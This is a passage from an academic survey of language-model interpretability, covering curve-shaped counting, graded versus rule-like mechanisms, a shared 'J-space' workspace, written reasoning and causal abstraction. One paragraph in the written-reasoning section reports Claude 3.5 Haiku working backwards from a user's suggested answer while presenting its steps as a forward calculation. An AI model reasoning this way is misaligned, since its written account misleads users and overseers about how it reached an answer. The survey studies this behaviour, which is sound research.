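The model stores the count as a position on a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found this curve by averaging the model's states for each count from 1 to 150, and it lies almost entirely within six dimensions. They had already found ten features that respond to particular stretches of the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A linear probe could also predict the count very accurately, which might have suggested that the model stores it along a single direction. This is another case in which a successful probe gives a misleading picture of the code.

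A curve is a sensible compromise. If the counts lay on a straight line, the model would have to make the vectors for high counts enormous or put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, which is far too many. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates nearby counts.

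The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. The model stores the width of earlier lines on another curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

To see why this works, suppose each character corresponds to two degrees on a circle, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that rotates every count forward by 16 degrees aligns the two, and their inner product reaches its maximum of 1. For a count of 30, the inner product would be 0.91, and for a count of 10 it would be 0.44. The same rotation also aligns a count of 72 with a width of 80, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each width. If the model stored both quantities as plain numbers, the corresponding operation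 would multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer, without indicating that the limit was near.

On the model's actual curve, one boundary head can't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17. Several heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs separates all the relevant distances. Finally, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If the two numbers are plotted as coordinates, a diagonal line separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, a simple boundary of this kind 91% of the time gave a higher score to a place that needed a line break than to one that didn't.

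Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the part of the model's state that encodes the count. Replacing it within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing it made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere.

They also constructed a visual illusion for the model. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one, although the line's length was unchanged. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect mostly looked like pieces of code.

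The rule "start a new line if the next word doesn't fit" therefore describes the model's behaviour well but not exactly, as Smolensky's view predicts. The illusion also fits the heuristics view, however, because starting the count at "@@" is a habit that is useful in code but fails elsewhere. The evidence for the curves is strong, but it comes from one task, which the model does unusually well. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, and they described the choice of the next word using separate features, not curves. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up with other models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

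### Grammar and word meaning

Length is a quantity, so it's not very surprising that a model represents it on a curve. Grammar is a harder case for the continuous view, because English has no verb form between "is" and "are". Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that language models can handle both because the same machinery can behave in a graded or an almost discrete way.

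She starts from language, which she thinks neither tradition captures alone. "A student is crossing the street" is right and "a student are" is wrong. But "a group of students is crossing" and "a group of students are crossing" are both acceptable, because "group" is singular in form and plural in meaning. In "the frightened child", "frightened" could be a verb form, meaning that something frightened the child, or an adjective like "sad". Word meaning is even less regular, and nobody can state a rule for when to use "fast" rather than "swift".

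Neural networks can produce both kinds of behaviour because they contain nonlinear functions. Boleda's example is the sigmoid,

$\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$.

The logistic function's output rises from 0.50 to 0.73 when its input rises from 0 to 1, but by less than 0.002 when its input rises from 6 to 7. Near zero, the output varies gradually with the input, while far from zero the function acts almost like a switch, with an output close to 0 or 1. The softmax function in attention heads behaves similarly. If one of two positions scores one point higher than the other, it gets 73% of the attention, and if it scores ten points higher, it gets more than 99.99%.

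Boleda reviews evidence that trained models show both rule-like and graded behaviour. In BERT, an older language model, one attention head links possessives to their nouns. In "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", it attends sharply from "its" to "plant" across five intervening tokens. Another BERT head spreads its attention widely, with no obvious pattern. In Gemma 2B, a single circuit handles subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. BERT also represents word meaning in a graded way, as the similarity between its representations of a word in different sentences corresponds to people's judgements of how close the meanings are.

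Her favourite example comes from a translation system that predates transformers. It translated "the interested parties" into Spanish as "las partes interesadas", which is feminine. When researchers changed the activation of one neuron, the system produced "los partidos interesados", which is masculine and refers to political parties. In an earlier version of the paper, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (2025), she also reports that changing one neuron turned a French verb from past to present tense.

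These examples show that a small part of a network can control a grammatical property, but they are less convincing as evidence of discreteness. Boleda counts a mechanism as near-symbolic if a small part of the network has a causal role in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. But the size of the part doesn't determine whether it varies by degrees or switches between distinct states. The sudden change in the Spanish translation doesn't show discreteness either, because the system had to output one word or the other. A better test would be to change the neuron's activation gradually and see whether the states in later layers shift smoothly or jump. The sharp attention heads are better evidence, because their near-discreteness can be observed inside the model.

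Boleda admits that her definition is fuzzy. She also discusses a reviewer's objection that researchers haven't shown that these parts work as symbols in a larger system and can support general rules or logical inference. She replies that there is tentative evidence of reuse across tasks. For instance, parts of the GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something also help to name the colour of an object mentioned earlier.

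Her position is compatible with Smolensky's view that discrete behaviour could emerge from a continuous system. Her account suggests that this should happen where functions such as the sigmoid operate far from their middle range, so rules should be a good approximation there and a poor one elsewhere.

### A kind of computation or a medium for any kind?

"Geometric" might describe a distinct kind of computation, or only the medium in which a network carries out any kind of computation. Levin (2026) defends the first view in a preprint, *Epistemology of Generative AI*. He argues that a neural network turns each token into a position in a space of meanings, and that moving through this space produces knowledge in a way that is neither symbolic reasoning nor the recombination of statistical patterns. He holds that this can be true even though the network runs on a conventional computer, because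 such a computer can also simulate the weather, and that does not make the weather the kind of computation the computer performs.

Levin relies on the properties of spaces with many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, for example, random vectors whose entries have a typical size of 1 nearly all have a length close to √768, or about 27.7. From any one point, the farthest of the others is barely farther away than the nearest. Levin concludes that direction has to carry meaning, because distance no longer can as it does in ordinary space. But these results concern random points, and training makes a model's states far from random. Haiku's curve is useful because 42 is closer to 43 than to 90. Levin does include such learned structure in his account, but it explains more than the number of dimensions does, since an untrained network has just as many.

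Smolensky's paper contains a better argument for a distinct kind of computation. Unlike symbols, which are either the same or different, vectors can be close together or far apart, and these distances affect how a network generalises. A program can store the counts 42 and 43 under any two labels, and the choice of labels doesn't make it likely to confuse them. A model that stores counts on a curve will tend to confuse neighbouring counts, and what it has learned about one will partly carry over to the next. If a model's errors and generalisations follow these distances, a description that omits the distances omits part of the explanation.

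One can argue that geometry is only a medium, since vectors can encode almost anything. Tensor products encode nested symbolic structures in vectors and allow exact recovery of the parts. Othello-GPT encodes its board as directions and uses collections of local rules to compute it. Even Haiku uses its curves for steps that a programmer would recognise, as it counts, subtracts and compares the result with a length. Gurnee and colleagues say that the same mechanism can be described either as separate features that excite and inhibit one another or as rotations of a curve. They accept both descriptions but prefer the curve where it is available because it is simpler.

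The argument from the medium seems right about *what* these models compute. Learning that a model uses vectors doesn't tell us whether it follows a general procedure, applies local rules or matches fragments of its training text. But geometry can explain things that the procedure doesn't. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted others, because a single head could not produce enough curvature. The instruction "subtract the count from the width" gives no reason to expect several heads. How much of the mechanism belongs in a description of the algorithm depends on how one restricts the mapping between the algorithm and the network.

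## The view that several kinds of mechanism coexist

The findings so far point to several kinds of mechanism. Llama3-70B has states that represent roles, Othello-GPT relies on local rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku compares positions on curves, and GPT-3 learned a shortcut for the last digit of a product. These are different models, so each might have its own organisation. On the coexistence view, however, a single large model contains mechanisms of all these kinds, and the task and the input determine which of them govern the output.

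Beckmann and Queloz (2025) develop this view most fully in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, so they rank a model's mechanisms by how much each one connects. They put memorised strings, n-gram statistics and heuristics that exploit shallow correlations at the bottom, and count only the three levels above these as understanding.

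### From stored strings to compact circuits

The lowest of the three is conceptual understanding, in which a feature unifies the different appearances of one thing. An example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages, and to photographs of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would respond to the same inputs, so the feature must also be specific to this bridge. It is, since it activates most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present. The feature must also affect what the model does. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

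The next level is state-of-the-world understanding, which links features that aren't connected by definition. The concept of the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't include its location in San Francisco, so a model has to learn the connection as a fact. In a simplified MLP layer, one neuron would detect the bridge and a single large weight would connect it to a feature for San Francisco. Real models spread such links over many neurons. Beckmann and Queloz also include states that a model updates as a situation changes, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The links have to match the facts, and the model has to use them. In Othello-GPT, for example, editing the representation of a disc changes which moves the model predicts.

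Principled understanding is the highest level, where a compact circuit generates the answers to a whole class of problems and the model no longer needs to store them. The main example is the small network that switched from memorising answers to modular addition problems to using a general method. A circuit can be general without reaching this level. An ordinary induction head works equally well on "Harry Potter" and on random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz say it doesn't embody a principle connecting facts.

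The hierarchy ranks how much a model understands, which is not quite the same as classifying its mechanisms. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board counts as state-of-the-world understanding, but the network seems to compute it with local rules that belong near the bottom of the hierarchy. So even a single prediction by a small network can involve several levels. Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms carry out a given task in a given model, rather than where language models as a class stand in the hierarchy.

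### Mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. A large model has so much capacity that training barely limits how many mechanisms it develops, and a better mechanism doesn't have to displace a worse one. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the words "plays" and "sport" activate a pathway that raises the scores of several sports, including basketball and football. The name activates another pathway that raises the score of basketball and lowers the scores of the alternatives. Models also seem to add numbers by several parallel routes.

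A few well-chosen examples can't show that whole models work this way. Beckmann and Queloz therefore cite a broader 2025 test by Merullo and colleagues, which measures how much a model's average prediction error rises when someone changes its weights slightly. Even a small change to a weight that the model uses on most texts increases the average error sharply, while changing a weight it uses only to recite one passage damages that passage but hardly affects the average. When Merullo and colleagues removed components that hardly affected the average, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text in the prompt.

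This is good evidence that recitation and reasoning depend on partly different weights. But the test sorts weights by how widely the model uses them, not by what they do. A general algorithm for a rare task would look much like a memorised passage, because both would matter for only a few texts.

### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it used both a shortcut and a longer inference. The shortcut linked Dallas directly to Austin, while the longer inference first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

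To find out, they trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, which approximates what those layers compute using features of which only a few are active at a time. They then graphed how the active features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score for "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

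To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features in Haiku itself with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore helps cause the answer. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the direct path should still have favoured "Austin", but the two-step path evidently outweighed it. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so we can't infer from this result how the two paths compare without intervention.

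The other case is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model picked candidate rhymes in advance rather than improvising until the end of the line and then looking for one, as might be expected of a model that predicts one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated "green" instead, it wrote one that ended in "green". In both cases the words before the rhyme also changed to lead up to the new ending. Similar interventions worked on most of the other poems they tried.

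Haiku can use a representation of a word it hasn't reached yet to choose the words before it. This is compatible with training on next-token prediction, since a model predicts the middle of a line better if it already represents a suitable ending. The finding is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models track only surface statistics, though such statistics may still explain much of how the model chooses the words in between.

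Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases are therefore likely to be those whose mechanisms were easiest to identify, so we can't use them to estimate how often Haiku works through intermediate steps or plans ahead. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why an attention head moves information from one position rather than another.

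Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, raise a more general worry about such substitutes. Researchers have to impose abstractions on a model to make it understandable, and may then mistake these for the model's own concepts. The interventions partly answer this worry, because the researchers edited Haiku itself and not only the substitute. They show that the direction labelled "Texas" has the effect one would expect of a representation of Texas, but not that the model's own concept matches the label exactly.

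### A shared workspace

Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and work largely in isolation. They think a model's mechanisms sometimes activate or inhibit one another but seem to lack central control. In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic published evidence of more coordination than this suggests, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

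The Anthropic researchers borrowed the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. The researchers looked for states with a similar function in language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took no position on whether such models have experiences.

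They began by looking for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$, one can calculate how a small change in it would alter the final-layer state at the same or any later position $t'$. The researchers averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

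$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}\right]$.

The Jacobian lens uses a matrix $J_\ell$ to translate a state in the middle of the model into its average effect at the end. The model's usual output step then turns that effect into a score for every token. The averaging separates what a state is generally about from its effect in a single prompt. In the Dallas prompt, a state for Texas helps produce "Austin", but over many texts it would more often lead the model to say "Texas".

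Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at any time. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the states that can be built from a small number of them. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The researchers had selected these directions only for their connection to speech, but found that they also have other functions. The model can hold a concept in the J-space when told to, and can use it for intermediate steps in reasoning. It can also use the same content for different tasks. Once France is represented there, for example, the model can name its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex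 reasoning. The J-space contains only a small part of what the model represents, and it has this role only in a middle band of layers.

A training experiment supports the link between what a model is disposed to say and how it reasons silently. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the representations that the training had added to the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

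A shared format reduces the number of connections that a model with many mechanisms needs. Fodor and Pylyshyn's simple network needed a separate connection for every inference, but if one mechanism can write "Texas" in a format that many others read, it doesn't need a separate link to each of them. This makes the mechanisms less isolated than Beckmann and Queloz supposed, at least in complex reasoning. A shared format lets mechanisms build on one another's results, but it doesn't determine which mechanism prevails when their results conflict. The researchers saw some competition for access to the J-space, but they couldn't say whether it resembles the sharp competition that workspace theory describes in the brain.

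The edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged recitation and factual recall but mostly spared reasoning. Suppressing the J-space had roughly the opposite effect, damaging complex reasoning but sparing fluent speech and simple recall. Opposite impairments are stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than either impairment alone, because a general loss of ability would affect the harder task first in both cases. The comparison is loose, however, since the two studies used different models and methods.

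The lens may account for some of the J-space's apparently broad influence. The researchers found that J-space directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do. But a direction remains after the lens's averaging only if later layers treat it similarly in many contexts, so the method selects broadly used directions. This selection doesn't explain why earlier layers also write to them so widely, or why suppressing them affects reasoning more than fluency. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it probably gives an incomplete picture of the workspace.

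The analogy with the brain has limits too. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and it broadcasts information in a single pass through the layers rather than through repeated loops. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the study as neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. They had discussed it with Anthropic's researchers in several rounds while it was in progress, and some of the later findings came in response to their questions.

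### Written reasoning

Models can also coordinate their mechanisms by writing out intermediate steps. If Haiku writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, the next pass through the network only has to retrieve the capital of Texas. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) emphasises that such models use their own text as a scaffold, so they can try an approach, notice an error and start again. Later training strengthens this ability by rewarding solutions that people prefer or that a program can verify.

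A transformer can compute more when it writes out steps, because each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers that write intermediate steps can solve every problem that single-step transformers can, as well as some others.

Written tokens are also discrete, like classical symbols and unlike most states inside the network. Suppose the model's internal state favours Texas over Oklahoma by 70% to 30%. Once the model has written "Texas", the token is the same as it would have been at 99%. Small uncertainties therefore don't build up from step to step as they might in a chain of continuous states, but a wrong choice is written just as definitely as a right one. Later positions can still attend to the internal states behind earlier tokens, so they may pick up some of the original uncertainty.

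A model that reasons in writing therefore has a memory much like a classical machine's, but the network that reads and extends this memory need not follow classical rules. It can still perform better on one step than another because the words are more familiar. Kempt and Lavie conclude that the stochastic-parrot metaphor no longer fits these models. They are right that a system that gains information from its own output does more than a parrot, but this is a fact about the whole process and doesn't show which mechanisms produce each step.

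The steps a model writes may also not be the ones that determine its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, a user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and said they had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to a value that would produce it, although the text read like an ordinary forward calculation.

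### Universal computation without training

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove that some language models can in principle simulate any algorithm if they can keep adding to their own output without limit.

Their proof uses a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it finds the rule for the first two symbols, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. With the rule AB → C, for example, the string ABD becomes BDC, and the system next looks up BD. The researchers' system has 1,857 rules and 249 symbols, and it can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

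A language model can replace the rule table. A program gives the model the first two symbols of the string, adds its output to the string and moves along by one symbol. If the model applies all 1,857 rules correctly and always gives the same output for the same input, every step of the simulation will be correct, however long it runs. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that contains the full set of rules and gets the openly available model Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct to apply every one correctly.

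They then did the same with untrained networks. They kept each network's random weights fixed and trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. They tried 30 sets of random weights for each of three architectures. Once the networks were large enough, they found a working codebook every time. The codebook translates each symbol separately, so the random network still has to combine the two symbols in a way that distinguishes the rules.

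Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because a person can give it instructions in ordinary language, but doesn't give the model its computational power. They add that a model's failure at a computable task is in principle a failure to find the right prompt.

That conclusion is correct about what is possible, but it reveals little about how a trained model is organised. A random network passes the test without having learned any variables, heuristics or world model, so passing can't be evidence that a model has them. The model's part in the computation is only a lookup in a finite table. Blockhead's method, with a much smaller table, would be enough for each step. The universality comes from repeating the lookup on a memory that can grow without limit. When Haiku answers a question about Dallas, its prompt doesn't simulate a Turing machine. Its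 answer depends on the mechanisms that training produced, which the proof doesn't describe.

### Is a mixture specific enough?

A view that allows every kind of mechanism may be too permissive to explain anything. Its defender can credit a general circuit when a model solves an unusual problem and blame an interfering heuristic when it fails. Nguyen's after-the-fact choice of n-gram rules had a similar weakness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, report growing calls for claims in the field to be falsifiable and reproducible, and the bare claim that several mechanisms coexist isn't falsifiable.

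Beckmann and Queloz sometimes come close to explaining results after the fact. For example, they suggest that Othello-GPT may switch to simpler heuristics near the end of a game, although late edits to its board state still worked.

Proponents' best example of a conflict between mechanisms involves syllogisms. Researchers found a circuit that processes an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to its content can override the circuit. Models are less likely to accept "apples are vegetations, vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than "apples are edible fruits, edible fruits are fruits, so apples are fruits". Both arguments are valid, but the first has absurd premises. A mixture account should predict how implausible the premises must be before the content mechanisms override the circuit. It should also predict that disabling those mechanisms makes the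 model accept more valid arguments with absurd premises.

Conflicts are informative because mechanisms that agree are hard to tell apart from the model's output. Suppose Haiku's two-step path adds 3 to the score of the relevant state's capital, its shortcut adds 1 to the score of "Austin", and the only alternative is "Sacramento". On the original prompt, "Austin" scores 4 and "Sacramento" scores 0, which gives "Austin" a probability of about 98%. The probability is the same if the shortcut adds 3 and the two-step path adds 1. If Texas is replaced with California, however, "Sacramento" gets about 88% in the first case and "Austin" gets about 88% in the second. Researchers could predict the result by measuring each path's contribution on other prompts. A large departure from the prediction would suggest that the contributions don't simply add up, perhaps because one path suppresses the other.

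Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account of how models retrieve linked items from a list comes closest to this standard. They specify which mechanisms coexist, how they combine and when some of them fail. Nobody has yet produced a comparable account of a language model's behaviour across many tasks.

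## What makes it true that a network carries out a computation

Researchers say that Llama3-70B looks up roles and that Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a character count with a line width. But a network contains only numbers and arithmetic on them. To claim that the arithmetic carries out a particular procedure, a researcher needs a mapping that pairs states of the network with steps of the procedure. If any mapping is allowed, such claims are too easily made true.

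### Rocks that run programs

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed, roughly, that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the states of the computation and follow one another in the right order. Putnam himself in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, argued that this requirement is so loose that almost any object would count as a computer.

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun passes through slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we map r1 and r3 to A, and r2 and r4 to B, the rock carries out the machine's computation. Since the rock never repeats a state while it warms, we could map its states to any other sequence just as easily. Philosophers call this a triviality argument, because we learn nothing about an object from a description that fits every object.

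David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping for the rock covers only what actually happened, while a real machine would have behaved differently if its state had been different. He also objected that the mapping leaves out the parts that make up the state in most computations, as in a computer's memory. He therefore described computations whose state is a list of values, such as (1, 0, 1), and required a separate part of the physical system for each place in the list. Changing one part must then affect the others as the computation specifies. The mapping for the rock doesn't identify any part that we could change to turn the 0 into a 1.

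### Matching interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this reply with tools from the study of causation. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from those of other variables. In a network the variables are activations, and in an algorithm they are inputs, intermediate results and outputs. The simplest way to intervene on a variable is to fix its value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

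Suppose τ translates states of a network L into states of an algorithm H, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two translations fit if

$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If both routes always lead to the same place, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In the most straightforward case, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons, and the translation ignores the remaining neurons.

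The most useful interventions in practice are interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. The researcher replaces the values of a group of neurons with those they take on another input, then does the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This makes the relation between network and algorithm a matter of degree, which is convenient because trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly.

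### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling and a frowning face. The answer is no for two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, though very young children and chimpanzees need some help from symbols. Some researchers have argued that the task requires a symbolic architecture.

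An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for the second two. The answer is yes if B1 equals B2.

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Here each input is 0 or 1. Every neuron calculates a weighted sum and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The neurons in the first hidden layer are

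$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$,

$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$, $h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$.

If the first two inputs are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of the neurons is 1 and the other is 0. The sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore the size of the difference in the first pair, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ is the size of the difference in the second. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output neuron combines these with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

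$y = \text{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q))$.

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

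With inputs of 0 and 1, |p − q| alone would give the right answers. The negative weights matter for larger inputs, where both pairs can differ by unequal amounts. If p is 3 and q is 1, for example, |p − q| is 2, but subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the sum negative, so the answer is still yes. The weights must be slightly weaker than −1, or the network would also output 0 when only one pair differs.

We translate the network into the algorithm by setting B1 to 1 if $h_1$ equals $h_2$, and B2 to 1 if $h_3$ equals $h_4$. The translation ignores the second hidden layer because it has no counterpart in the algorithm.

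On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the values in the first pair are equal and those in the second are different, so the network's first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the answer is no. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). If we copy only $h_1$ and $h_2$ from this second run into the first, the hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), p and q are both 1, and the answer changes to yes. In the algorithm, the same swap changes B1 from 1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 0. B1 and B2 are then equal, so the algorithm also answers yes.

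With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 such swaps for B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 that replace both. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. They could disagree if we set the neurons to arbitrary values. For example, if we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1, the translation would map them to "same" because they are equal, but the network would compute p = 2 and treat the first pair as different. No input produces this state, so the translation can leave it undefined. Interchange interventions avoid the problem because they use only values that some input produces.

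### The same algorithm after a rotation

A trained network is unlikely to keep B1 and B2 in separate neurons. *Causal Abstraction* explains the difficulty with a tiny network that stores two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in two neurons whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees:

$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2$ and $y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$.

The input (1, 1) gives the state (1.28, 0.60), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). Suppose we want to change $x_1$ from 1 to 0 and keep $x_2$ at 1. Copying only the first neuron from the second run produces (0.34, 0.60), which corresponds to $x_1 = 0.12$ and $x_2 = 0.68$. This changes both variables and sets neither correctly. To change only $x_1$, we have to rotate the state back by 20 degrees, replace the first coordinate, and rotate it forward again.

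When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2. They found the variables only after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation. The researcher assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swapping these coordinates changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. After this rotation, the algorithm that describes the hand-built network also describes the trained one, although this isn't apparent from the trained network's weights.

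Geiger and colleagues allow for the rotation in their definition. They define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. A translation is a function that recodes the network's states without losing information. The definition leaves open which translations count, but a rotation is a mild one because it preserves all distances and angles between states.

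An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much a less restricted translation allows. A circuit has two intermediate variables. D1 checks whether the first pair is the same, D2 computes the final answer in a single step, and the output copies D2. The circuit never computes B2, which is whether the second pair is the same, and D1 has no effect on the answer. But we can recover B2, because the second pair is the same exactly when D1 equals D2. The circuit therefore implements the two-step algorithm under some translation. Under that translation, setting B1 to 1 means setting D1 to 1 and also replacing the function for D2 with one that looks only at the second pair. Many people would say that we have then built the algorithm ourselves, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the original circuit doesn't run it.

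### When every translation counts

If the translation is unrestricted, the triviality argument applies again. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any network then implements any algorithm for its task.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always lead to different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
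- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They proved, for instance, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly represents different inputs differently, if one ignores rounding.

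The proof constructs a translation that itself performs the algorithm's computation. Suppose we want to show that a network uses B1. The translation recodes the network's state so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. We choose one coordinate to stand for B1, and read its value by decoding the input from it and checking whether the first two objects match. The recoding doesn't change what the network does as long as nobody intervenes.

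When we swap the coordinate for B1, it identifies one input while the other coordinates identify another. If no input produces this combination naturally, we can choose which state of the network it stands for, so we pick one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused states to do this. The network then behaves as the algorithm predicts, but only because the researcher's translation contains the right answers, much as Blockhead's table contained its replies.

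### Algorithms in untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be found in practice, which a proof that they exist doesn't show. They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the task with two pairs, and compared three kinds of translation. One used individual neurons, one was linear, like a rotation, and one was a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear recodings. With linear translations, agreement with the two-step algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. With reversible networks, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used linear translations might therefore conclude that the third layer no longer contains the two comparisons, but would not conclude this after using a reversible network.

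They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex translation still achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

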